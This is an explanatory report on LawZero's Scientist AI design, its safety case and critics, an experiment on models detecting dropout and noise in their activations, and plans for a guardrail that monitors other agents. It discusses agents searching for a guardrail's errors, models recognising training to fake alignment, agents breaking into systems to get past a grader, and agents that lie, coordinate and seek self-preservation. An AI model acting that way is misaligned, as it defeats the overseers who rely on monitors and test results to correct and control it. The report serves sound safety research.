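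A network may contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge." The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, explained that a current language model may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would. Scientist AI is supposed to let users ask directly what it represents as true.

To argue that the system would be safe, Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer's written statements. If a rationale sounded convincing but did not support its conclusion, the Predictor would assign inconsistent probabilities to those statements, and training would penalise the inconsistency. If the best explanation of the data involved a scheming agent, the Explainer's statements should mention that agent, and an auditor could find it there.

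The protection is weaker when the Predictor answers in a single step, because it produces no chain of statements to inspect. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem, even with the Explainer. The network could hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, and an inner optimiser could use them while giving coherent explanations. Their answer to this objection relies on coordinated errors being rare, so it is no stronger than their case for a small R_shell and a small C_bad.

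### Forecasts that change what they predict

The footballer's trick is an example of performative prediction. To prevent it, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the Predictor only conditional questions during training, such as how likely a bank run would be if the Predictor announced a 10% chance, or a 60% chance. The Predictor would learn what each announcement leads to without gaining anything from the one that comes true. In the 2026 design, the Predictor receives no training signal from released forecasts.

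This removes the incentive, provided the Predictor answers the conditional questions well. But to grade an answer about a 60% forecast, developers need to know what would have happened if someone had published that forecast, and usually nobody did. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts influence events, and adding the results to the training data. Such cases would teach the Predictor the form of the question, but they would be a poor guide to real events such as a market panic. An error would most likely produce a bad forecast rather than a hidden goal, though a bad forecast could still do damage if the Guardrail relied on it.

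### Criticism from outside

Most of the criticism on research forums is about LawZero's earlier papers rather than the July theorem, but some of it also applies to the theorem.

A commenter discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could then arise wherever its model of the world failed to match reality. The commenter stressed that this could happen without hidden goals or inaccurate predictions. That is a problem for the July argument, which relies on counting coordinated errors, because there are none to count if all the predictions are accurate. Safety then depends on whether the Guardrail works when its probabilities are right. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume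 that it does for each deployment.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, considers a user who asks how to cure cancer. An honest answer might be a plan that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. In the July design, the Predictor would only estimate how likely such a plan is to work, and the Guardrail could withhold the estimate, but a user who received it could still build the agent. The post also argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science. Bengio and colleagues would leave that to people or to the Scaffold. The Scaffold could use tools to reduce the error in a current answer, but they would not train the Predictor to steer the world through its tool use.

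*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a different bound on the harm an agent's action might cause, which Bengio and other researchers published in 2025. It mainly criticizes two assumptions: that the true explanation of the data is among those the system considers, and that all the candidate explanations could in principle be listed one by one. But it calls the bound a precise and honest first step. The July paper keeps the first assumption in its argument for accuracy. The proof of the new bound does not use that assumption, but the bound measures danger by the posterior, which is less reliable if every explanation the system considers is wrong.

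A later paper, *AI Safety* (September 2026), treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger set of protections and recommends adding other, partly independent controls. This makes sense if the bound might be vacuous, because a separate control could still catch a harmful action that the Predictor had misjudged. The paper does not estimate C_bad or R_shell.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit the safety case to one danger, a Predictor that develops goals of its own. They exclude deliberate misuse, so a Predictor could meet every condition and still help someone plan an attack. They also exclude isolated errors caused by insufficient data or computing power, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. For instance, two Predictors that forecast the same market might influence each other's results.

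The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the training data or the prior to make the posterior itself harmful. It does not cover people who search for queries that the Predictor gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues do not say which harms designers should guard against, a choice they describe as important and very difficult.

These exclusions affect the main use that LawZero has in mind. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development there, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems" in LawZero's announcement. The safety case supports part of that claim, that the Guardrail is unlikely to have goals of its own. But even if the Predictor's errors were not coordinated, an agent with bad intentions could search for them and exploit them. Suppose a Guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, at random. An agent that tried 10,000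 variants would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### Experiments that could count against it

Bengio and colleagues propose tests for several of their assumptions. Most would have to wait for a working Predictor, though researchers could try some on small models.

| Assumption | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Train many networks from independent random starts and search for dangerous ones with nearly the same loss | Many dangerous Predictors in one band |
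| Training does not favour dangerous Predictors | Among networks with nearly the same loss, check whether information available to training, such as gradients, identifies a stand-in for the dangerous group | The information identifies the group reliably |
| Added noise dilutes any accidental concentration | Add controlled noise during training | The dangerous fraction stays the same or grows |
| Facts explain the data better than opinions do | Inspect the Explainer's proposals, and compare answers about a claim with answers about who made it | The explanations depend mainly on who said what |
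| The Predictor understands statements as people intend them | Paraphrase, translate and contradict the same statement | Answers change with the wording, or contradict one another |
| Confident errors become rare with more training | Measure how often the Predictor is more certain than the evidence justifies | The rate stops falling while it is still too high for safe use |

The table has no test for the premise that serious harm requires many coordinated false answers, because the premise depends on which harm the designers choose. A team could examine it by looking for one or two modest errors that would be enough to cause that harm.

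Bengio and colleagues state that experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small but cannot establish it on their own. A deliberate search may find a dangerous Predictor without revealing how common such Predictors are. Random sampling can measure this, but only with enormous samples. If researchers drew *N* Predictors at random from a loss band and found none dangerous, they could say with 95% confidence that the dangerous fraction was below about 3/*N*. To support the 10⁻⁹ figure used above, they would need to test three billion Predictors from that band alone. Any realistic case for a small R_shell will therefore need a better theory of how errors in neural networks are related.

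## Building and testing the parts

Most of those tests need a Predictor, and LawZero has not published one. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page presented three works besides the safety case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and *The Scientist AI* explain the danger and the design. The third reports an experiment on language models that other organisations had trained. The page offered no contextualized dataset, benchmark or trained model.

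### Plans and job advertisements

The Gates Foundation grant that LawZero announced in August 2025 was partly for benchmarks. Benchmarks are among the easier things to release, because other researchers can use them without access to Scientist AI. Fifteen months later, LawZero's research page listed no benchmarks. LawZero has advertised for a *Director, Evaluations* to lead a new testing team, and the job includes designing benchmarks. The director would also have to hire most of the team, about eight to ten people, in the first three to six months.

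LawZero may well have unpublished prototypes. Its job advertisement *ML Developer (Applied Research)* describes turning "research ideas and prototypes" into dependable tools and helping to "start applying the Scientist AI to real-world problems". But the advertisement describes work LawZero wants done, so it is weak evidence about what the staff have already built.

The advertisements are a better guide to how LawZero plans to work. Its *Senior ML Research Scientist* would adapt existing frontier models and fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose). Its *Senior ML Data Platform Developer* would build the data systems for LawZero's own "next-generation frontier models", with software that can process petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Fine-tuning is much cheaper and could produce a guardrail sooner. It also fits a 2025 report by TRT World that LawZero would use open-source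 models to train its system. The safety case, however, applies to a Predictor that has learned only from contextualized data. A guardrail made by fine-tuning another developer's model might work well, but LawZero would have to show that the July theorem's premises still held before using the theorem to argue that the guardrail was safe.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), an enthusiastic article from a book of ideas for the coming year. In July, Catherine Saine had told Patriquin that LawZero still saw "multiple pathways" for how people would use its work.

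### An experiment on existing language models

The published experiment tested whether language models can detect interference with their internal workings. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) covers eight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families, with between 8 and 36 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models' developers have released those parameters, so anyone can run the models and alter what happens inside them. An earlier version of the paper, which LawZero's research page still summarises, covered only four Llama, Olmo and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters.

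Each layer of a language model represents each word, or piece of a word, in a text as a long list of numbers called activations. The team disturbed these numbers in two ways. Dropout sets each number to zero with probability *p* and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.5, the list 2, −1, 0.5, 4 might become 4, 0, 1, 0. Gaussian noise adds to each number a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, the same list might become 2.07, −1.12, 0.46, 4.03.

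Neither disturbance pushes the numbers in any particular direction on average. For an activation *h*, the average after dropout is

(1 − *p*) × *h*/(1 − *p*) + *p* × 0 = *h*,

and the average after adding noise is also *h*. They differ in how widely the results scatter. The variance is *h*²*p*/(1 − *p*) under dropout, so large activations change more than small ones, while under Gaussian noise it is σ² for every activation. A simple statistical program with access to the activations should therefore be able to tell them apart, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out. What they wanted to know was whether the model itself could do so and put the difference into words.

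In the easiest test, the researchers showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them and asked which one it was. They supplied the opening words "The answer is:" and recorded the model's most likely next word, so it could not reason in writing first. Each setting had at least 1,000 trials. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but once the disturbance was strong enough, every model reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100%.

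A model might have scored well only because the disturbance made it pick the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. To check, the team asked easy questions about the content, such as which of two sentences was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have got half of these wrong. All eight models answered almost perfectly until the disturbance became strong enough to damage their comprehension. For the later tests, the team used only strengths at which a model still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, that meant dropout rates between 0.18 and 0.54.

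The team then showed a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. With undisturbed sentences, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest disturbance levels, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time under dropout and 95.9% under noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered "yes", although it was good at picking the disturbed sentence out of two. Its developer had released a version from each training stage, so the team could trace the reason. A stage that taught it which answers people prefer had made it more inclined to answer "no" to anything unclear, such as a question about how a coin had landed, but had not reduced its sensitivity to the disturbance. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing.

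### Dropout or noise?

Naming the disturbance was much harder. The team disturbed one sentence and offered "dropout" and "noise" as answers, in random order. Most models did slightly better than chance overall, but they often got worse as the disturbance grew stronger, which is hard to explain if they really recognized it. Only Qwen3-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B improved on both dropout and noise as the disturbance grew stronger.

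Qwen3-32B had a heavy bias towards answering "dropout". Its share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Disturbance | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |

If half the trials used each disturbance, its overall accuracy would rise from about 50% to 57%. It would still be a poor detector, since it called strong noise "dropout" in most cases. But a growing bias toward "dropout" cannot by itself explain the improvement, because it would have raised the first row and lowered the second. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation, since the rise from 4.4% to 14.5% is about eight times the standard error of the difference, assuming 1,000 trials at each setting.

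The bias mostly disappeared when the team used the names "masking" and "jitter". With these names, Qwen3-32B correctly identified noise in up to 86.7% of trials. The team also tried 50 unrelated pairs of names on both Qwen models, including "X"/"Y" and "vanilla"/"chocolate". None gave the same pattern, so the meaning of the words mattered, and the disturbances were not just pushing the models towards one of any two answers.

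In another control, the team gave each model a few labelled examples in the prompt, with the word "dropout" after a sentence with dropout and "noise" after one with noise. Then it swapped the labels. A model that treated the words as arbitrary names should learn equally well either way. If the model already associated "dropout" with the right disturbance, the swapped labels should make learning harder, much as people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "blue" printed in red.

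Both Qwen models learned worse from the flipped labels. For Qwen3-32B, swapping "X" and "Y" made a much smaller difference, and whether it helped or hurt depended on which disturbance was stronger. Fornasiere and colleagues take this as further evidence that the two models had some prior grasp of the correct names. Gemma4-31B showed a weaker version of the pattern. With enough correct examples, three of the eight models averaged more than 75%, but Llama3.1-8B stayed close to chance. The project page for the earlier version had reported a small improvement for Llama3.1-8B.

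No one knows how the two Qwen models connect the words to the disturbances. According to their technical manuals, none of the eight models had undergone either disturbance in training. Their training text would have included descriptions of dropout, a standard topic in machine learning, but such descriptions would not obviously teach a network to recognise dropout in its own activations. The team ruled out one simple explanation for the first test's results, that models assign a lower probability to a disturbed sentence. Most models assigned the second sentence a higher probability when it was disturbed than when it was not.

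### Could a model recognise that it is in training?

Developers who use dropout generally apply it during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few connections, and turn it off when people use the model. A model that recognised dropout would therefore have evidence that it was in training, regardless of the prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues call this possibility "training awareness".

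If a model preferred a different answer from the one its developers reward, giving that answer in training would lead to an update that changed its preferences. It could preserve them by giving the rewarded answer during training, then give its own answer afterwards. This would mislead developers who judged the model by its behaviour in training.

The experiment supports only the first step of that story. The models answered questions about the disturbance because the team asked them to. The team did not test whether any model behaved differently on an ordinary task when dropout was on. It also did not train any model with dropout to see whether recognition improved, which it names as a key question for future work. The models were much smaller than frontier models, and when the team asked them for names, the prompt listed the options.

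Fornasiere and colleagues note on their project page that this clue should be fairly easy to remove. Many recent language models are trained without dropout anyway. Other clues are harder to hide. The current version of the paper cites Anthropic's report that its recent models can distinguish training material from what they meet in use. It also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while reasoning about how to get past the program grading them. Those models could have relied on the content of their tasks, which would still be a clue without dropout.

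The experiment did not involve any part of Scientist AI, but its result bears on the safety case, in which Bengio and colleagues propose adding controlled noise during training to dilute any accidental build-up of dangerous Predictors. If developers added that noise to the activations and removed it after training, its presence or absence might indicate to the Predictor whether it was in training. Developers could check for this by comparing the Predictor's answers to the same safety questions with and without the noise.

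The team has released its code, so other researchers can repeat the tests. That makes this the easiest of LawZero's claims to check, though it concerns other developers' models.

### The state of each component

In the table, "nothing public found" means LawZero's research page, announcements and job advertisements point to no such release. LawZero may have unpublished work, and a staff member may have posted code elsewhere. Agentic extensions are agents that developers might one day build on top of the Predictor.

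| Component | Specified | Prototype published | Trained at scale | Tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Requirements and examples, but no finished algorithm | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found |
| Predictor | Inputs, outputs, training target and requirements | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found |
| Explainer | Its task and the main requirement for training it | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found |
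| Guardrail | A decision rule; designers must still define harm and choose the threshold | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found |
| Scaffold | Its role and rules for releasing answers | Nothing public found | Does not apply, since it is ordinary code | Nothing public found |
| Agentic extensions | A long-term aim that the safety case leaves out | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found |

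Training at scale will probably be the most expensive step. NVIDIA's donation is meant to support it, but LawZero reported no results when it announced the gift.

Some of the other gaps would be easy to fill. LawZero could test contextualization without a Predictor by running its software on a few thousand web pages, having people check which sentences it marked as facts, and publishing the error rate with the data. This would also show how the software treats borderline cases such as "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". LawZero could also try the Guardrail's rule with an existing language model in place of the Predictor. This could show how often the rule blocks harmless requests and how hard it is to write a usable definition of harm, though it would provide little evidence about whether a real Predictor would be honest.

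The Predictor and Explainer are harder to separate, because the Predictor learns to judge claims from statements the Explainer proposes. A first prototype of the central idea needs both, even if each is small. LawZero's *ML Research Developer* advertisement mentions experiments in "toy scenarios", where researchers know the truth about an artificial world and can check whether a system has inferred it from unreliable reports.

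### What a first demonstration should measure

Success in a toy world would show that the training can work, but not that it helps with real text. In its job advertisement for a director of evaluations, LawZero asks for benchmarks that apply equally to Scientist AI and frontier language models. That is the right comparison, because a new system may seem unusually honest or cautious when an ordinary model would do just as well on the same test.

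The first thing to measure is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The questions should concern events after the last date in the training data, because the system may have read the answers to earlier ones. If the Scaffold uses a search engine, it must also be unable to retrieve later documents. Nobody should publish the forecasts before the events, in case they influence the outcome.

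Calibration is not enough by itself. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. A system that gives every one of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Another system gives 250 of the events a 90% chance, and 225 of them happen. It gives the other 750 a 10% chance, and 75 happen. It is equally well calibrated but far more informative. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), captures the difference. The first system scores

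0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21,

and the second scores 0.09, where lower is better.

The Guardrail will also depend on very small probabilities, which take many more questions to test. If a system gives 1,000 events a 0.1% chance each, only one should happen, and two or three happening would prove little. With 10,000 events, 10 should happen, and 30 would be clear evidence that the system understates risk. Researchers will rarely have that many real disasters to ask about, so they will have to test small probabilities on more ordinary events and hope the result also holds for disasters.

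Flattery needs a different test, in which the system gets the same question with and without the user's opinion. A flattering system shifts its answer towards that opinion, but an honest one may do so too, because an opinion can be evidence. In the Milltown example, the newspaper's article left a 57% chance that the water was contaminated. If residents judge their water correctly 60% of the time, a resident's statement that it is safe should lower that chance to about 47%. A drop to 20% would look like flattery, as would a drop to 47% if the resident had no way of knowing whether the water was safe.

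Testers can avoid working out how much a user's opinion should change the Predictor's answer by choosing each opinion with a coin toss and saying so in the prompt. The opinion then carries no information, so an honest Predictor should give the same probability whichever way the coin fell. The average gap between its answers for the two outcomes directly measures flattery. Testers could also vary how upset or insistent the user sounds.

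A guardrail that blocks every action catches all the harmful ones, so testers of harm detection should also measure false alarms. To compare systems, they should set each one's threshold so that it blocks the same share of harmless actions, say 1%, and then measure how many harmful actions it catches. They should choose the thresholds on one set of actions and measure performance on another.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 90 of the harmful actions and blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be real. People reviewing the alarms would soon stop paying attention. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in 12 would be real. The harmful actions used in testing should include some by attackers who have studied the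 guardrail. LawZero's advertisement lists several kinds of attack to test, including hidden instructions in documents and the deliberate corruption of training data.

Tests should compare Scientist AI's accuracy with that of a language model that used the same total amount of computing, including the computing used to rewrite Scientist AI's training data. If contextualization makes the text 50% longer, the Predictor can train on only two thirds as much original material with the same amount of training computing, even before counting the computing used by the rewriting software. The two systems should also use similar amounts of computing per answer. If Scientist AI averages over 100 samples of the Explainer's statements, the language model should be given a similar amount of computing to reason before it answers.

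The comparison should include a language model further trained to report calibrated probabilities. Otherwise, Scientist AI might score better only because an ordinary chatbot has had little training in giving probabilities. Including a version of the Predictor trained on raw text would also help, since any advantage the full system had over that version could be credited to contextualization. Running the whole comparison at three or four model sizes would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with size, which matters more to a laboratory considering the method than a better score at one small size.

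Bengio told CBS News that a shorter-term aim is to show that another training method can avoid reward hacking, so LawZero may choose a narrower first demonstration. Researchers could give two models the same programming tasks, leave a flaw in the software that grades them, and count how often each model exploits it. They would also need to report how many tasks each model solved without exploiting the flaw, because a model that attempted no tasks would also have an exploit count of zero.

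Who runs the tests will affect how much people trust the results. LawZero wants its evaluations team to work independently of its researchers and product developers, and to bring in outside organisations for some of the attacks. The team would still report to LawZero's management. An outside organisation could add more credibility by keeping the questions and harmful actions secret until LawZero had finalised the model, the definition of harm and the threshold, and by publishing the results whatever they were.

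## Getting the system used in time

To get Scientist AI into use, Bengio planned in 2025 to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale, TRT World reported.

In April 2026 Bengio described the demonstration in more detail to 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It would also fine-tune existing open models, which gives up the mathematical guarantees but could show sooner whether a model becomes more honest without losing ability. Bengio hopes that such results would justify the cost of training a large model from scratch. He wants the plan to produce an "anytime answer", so that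 LawZero has something usable whenever time runs out, and something with stronger guarantees if it has more time.

Canada and Germany promised money in September 2026, earlier than the plan assumed and before LawZero had published any demonstration. Their contribution would pay for the proof of concept, but a frontier-scale model would cost billions by Wiblin's account. Bengio (2026) told AI researchers on 8 October that LawZero had "a plan to secure billions more" (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). Donors and governments might supply that money, but only the companies that run today's leading agents can put a guardrail around those agents.

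### A guardrail for other companies' agents

The guardrail would be LawZero's first product. Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems it could watch. The developers of such systems could build the guardrail into their services, or businesses that use their agents could add it. Podcast notes from RBC, the Canadian bank, single out finance and government as settings where trustworthy AI matters. A bank or a ministry might want a check that the agent's developer doesn't control.

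AI companies already monitor their agents, but Bengio sees a weakness in each of the usual methods. A small model trained to recognise certain harms costs little to run, but a more capable agent may evade it. A full-sized language model is harder to evade but may itself be deceptive, and Bengio compares it to a prison guard who can be corrupted. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which by his reading had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because its other models were less capable. If Anthropic doubts how Mythos will behave as an agent, it has some reason to doubt it as a monitor too.

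A company would gain a monitor with a different origin from its agent. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill, and Bengio agreed. But a company that already uses a full-sized model as a monitor pays much of that cost, and could replace that model with LawZero's. It would also have to accept some delay and some false alarms, and let LawZero's software see what its agents were doing.

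No AI company or government agency appears to have announced a trial as of November 2026. Bengio told Goldman in January that he had spoken with leaders across the major laboratories and that many shared his concerns. Agreeing to connect an unproven system to a commercial product would be a much bigger step, and LawZero would need a working guardrail before it could ask for that.

### A tool for researchers

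Laboratories, hospitals and drug companies could use Scientist AI without changing the agents they buy. Bengio has suggested using it in medicine and climate, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*.

Besides judging hypotheses, it could help researchers choose experiments. A good probabilistic predictor can also estimate "information gain", Bengio told 80,000 Hours, which measures how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is

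*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

The two theories about a new drug are equally likely to be true, but one gives the drug a 90% chance of working in a patient and the other gives it 10%. Before the trial, the chance that the drug works is 50%, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. If the researchers knew which theory was right, that uncertainty would fall to *H*(0.9), or about 0.47 bits. Treating one patient therefore yields about 0.53 bits of information about the theories. In a different group of patients, for whom the theories predict 60% and 40%, treating one patient would yield only about 0.03 bits, so the first experiment is about 18 times as informative.

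The calculation needs only probabilities, and a person can still decide whether to run the trial. Research is therefore the easiest use to adopt cautiously, especially since a wrong hypothesis will often fail in the laboratory. However, Scientist AI would have to compete with language models that researchers already use, and its advantage would depend on giving better calibrated answers. The Gates Foundation has funded work in this direction, but LawZero has not named a hospital, university or company that will try the system.

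### A basis for safer agents

In April 2025, before LawZero existed, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) presented non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents. A year later, Bengio admitted to 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the non-agentic part and could have explained the plan better.

The method would choose among an agent's possible actions by predicting how likely each is to achieve the user's goal and to respect a safety goal. Suppose an agent has to move a hospital's records to a new computer system. One plan has a 95% chance of finishing overnight and a 3% chance of losing records. A slower plan has a 90% chance of finishing and a 0.1% chance of losing records. If the limit on the risk of loss were 1%, the agent would choose the slower plan.

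Only an organisation able to train a frontier model could fully adopt Scientist AI. Bengio thinks that an agent of this kind would need about as much computing power as the best existing models, and said that "my little nonprofit wouldn't be able to do that". He argues that a company that built one would get an agent with safety guarantees and perhaps better reasoning, because the system has to break its arguments into statements it can check.

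Wiblin doubted the second benefit, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it promised better models. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics. He has since published the safety case for the Predictor, but it leaves out agents that developers build on top of it. Unsurprisingly, no company has volunteered to commit a very large training run to a design whose main safety argument does not yet cover the product it wants to sell.

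### Must the guardrail be as capable as the agent?

In 2025 Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In April 2026 he softened this, saying that a guardrail needs less computing than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm.

The guardrail needs to match the agent in judging the harm that the agent could cause, but not necessarily in other abilities. This is easy for some harms and very hard for others. A reviewer who could never write a complicated program may still see that it deletes the only backup, but recognising a hidden security flaw in that program may take as much skill as putting it there. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that an agent could outfox a much less intelligent guardrail.

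He also conceded that the case is "hopeless" if someone trains an agent to defeat a guardrail such as LawZero's first product, because no guardrail is perfect and the agent will eventually find its mistakes. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, in the same neural network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's uncertainty. LawZero could do this with its own future agents, but not with agents that another company has trained separately.

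Such a company could at least keep the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's training. If they were included, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to phrase actions so that the guardrail lets them through. Leaving them out would take discipline, because a record of blocked actions looks like excellent data for teaching an agent to behave well. Bengio also wants the system to estimate how reliable its answers are and to reject actions it cannot judge. This would help with unfamiliar tricks, as long as the guardrail detects that they are unfamiliar.

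A weaker guardrail could still be useful alongside other monitors. Suppose a company's existing monitor misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions and LawZero's misses 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 3 will get past both. If LawZero's guardrail misses every action that the existing monitor misses, all 10 will still get through. Wiblin similarly said that even a much less intelligent guardrail would be an independent judge, and Bengio agreed. Full parity matters most if a company relies on the guardrail alone.

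### Buyers want systems that act

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known argument that agents will outcompete systems such as Scientist AI. In the essay, a tool AI answers questions and leaves the actions to people. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and a person drives. Branwen argues that agents will be both more commercially valuable and more intelligent than tool AIs.

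The commercial argument is that people want results rather than advice, and a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. Suppose an AI system spends 60 minutes on a task and a person spends 10 minutes approving the result. If the system becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 70 minutes to 16, and approval takes 10 of those. Making the system even faster can save at most another 6 minutes, so the owner will be tempted to remove the person.

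Agents were already the companies' priority by 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that laboratories try to make their systems agentic because users want it. This demand counts more against Scientist AI as a research tool than as a guardrail, because a guardrail leaves the agent in place. It checks the agent's actions automatically, so the agent's owner gives up some speed and computing power but does not have to wait for a person to review them.

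Branwen's argument about intelligence is harder to answer. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also choose not to act when acting would not help. With enough data to learn when not to act, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, and often better.

Bengio responds that prediction and gathering information are separate problems. A predictor can make the best prediction from the information available without acting. To gather more information, the system could rank experiments by information gain and check that they are safe. He also says that the Predictor could learn practical skills from records of other agents' actions and the results.

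This reply accepts that acting helps a system to learn, but relies on someone else, or a later agentic version, to do the acting. The reply is stronger if more of a model's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data. Bengio points out that this stage of training has worked better than reinforcement learning, and Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But Wiblin recalled that knowledgeable language models used to struggle with tasks as simple as navigating a web page, and learned to do them only with a lot of extra training. LawZero could use its small models to test whether records of other agents' work can replace that training.

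### Whether the danger returns with the Scaffold

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so the best plan could be to let it act as an agent. In LawZero's design, this would happen if the Predictor correctly reported that such a plan was likely to work and the Scaffold or a user then carried it out. The Predictor would not need any wish to be free.

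LawZero relies on the Scaffold's auditable code and the Guardrail to prevent this. An auditor could therefore forbid the Scaffold from starting new agents, but it would be harder to foresee every action with the same effect, such as hiring a contractor to start one.

Choosing among plans also magnifies the Predictor's errors. Suppose the Scaffold compares 100 plans, each with a true 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will be around 75%, and the Scaffold will choose that plan because the Predictor overestimated its chance of success. A Scaffold that searches for plans with a low estimated risk will likewise tend to find ones whose risk the Predictor has underestimated. The problem gets worse as the Scaffold considers more plans, even though neither the code nor the Predictor has a hidden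 goal.

Bengio acknowledges this danger, which he calls over-optimisation. He again proposes training the planning and the safety judgements together, and keeping the planner away from actions about which the guardrail is uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantees can be extended to such an agent. He also said that installing a guardrail already means "entering the agentic world", because someone has to decide what to release. But a Scaffold that searches through thousands of plans has far more room to exploit errors than one that decides whether to publish a single answer.

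### Keeping up with frontier models

Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, as Wiblin noted in his summary. One measure of AI progress is the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR found in *Time Horizon 1.1* that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires an 80% success rate.

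At those rates, the tasks would become 7 to 17 times longer in the year after LawZero published its safety case. METR has warned that its tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and the trend, which is based mostly on software tasks, may not continue or apply to other kinds of work. But even at the slower rate, agents in late 2027 would be very different from the ones for which LawZero is designing its first guardrail.

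Bengio replies that LawZero does not have to win this race itself. The method changes the training objective and the way developers prepare the data, but it works with any type of neural network, so a company that adopted it could still use its latest techniques, such as improvements to memory. Bengio expects it to cost about as much as ordinary training.

Getting a company's attention may be the harder part. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies are so focused on keeping up with one another that they work on small changes to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company that had fallen behind would have less to lose and might try a different method. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a likely candidate. Bengio also hopes that middle powers such as Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia could work together and make safety their advantage. They would still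 need the computing power the companies have.

### More confident, and more worried about time

In 2026 Bengio became more hopeful about the method in his public statements, while growing more alarmed about the schedule. In January he told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. Now he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals were possible, and hoped to build them in "a reasonable number of years". In April he attributed the change mainly to about eight months of mathematical work. His confidence was based on the theory, since he had no results from a trained system.

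He was less hopeful about the world outside LawZero. In February, when the second International AI Safety Report appeared, *Yoshua Bengio*, published in Transformer, quoted him as saying that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. He said this put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

The agent incidents of 2026 added urgency. On 11 September, Bengio cited them in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* as his reason for asking what causes such behaviour. As before, he traced it to the imitation of human writing and to reinforcement learning, which can reward flattery and deception. Self-preservation may emerge even if it isn't rewarded directly, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Agents with overlapping goals can all benefit from communicating and working together.

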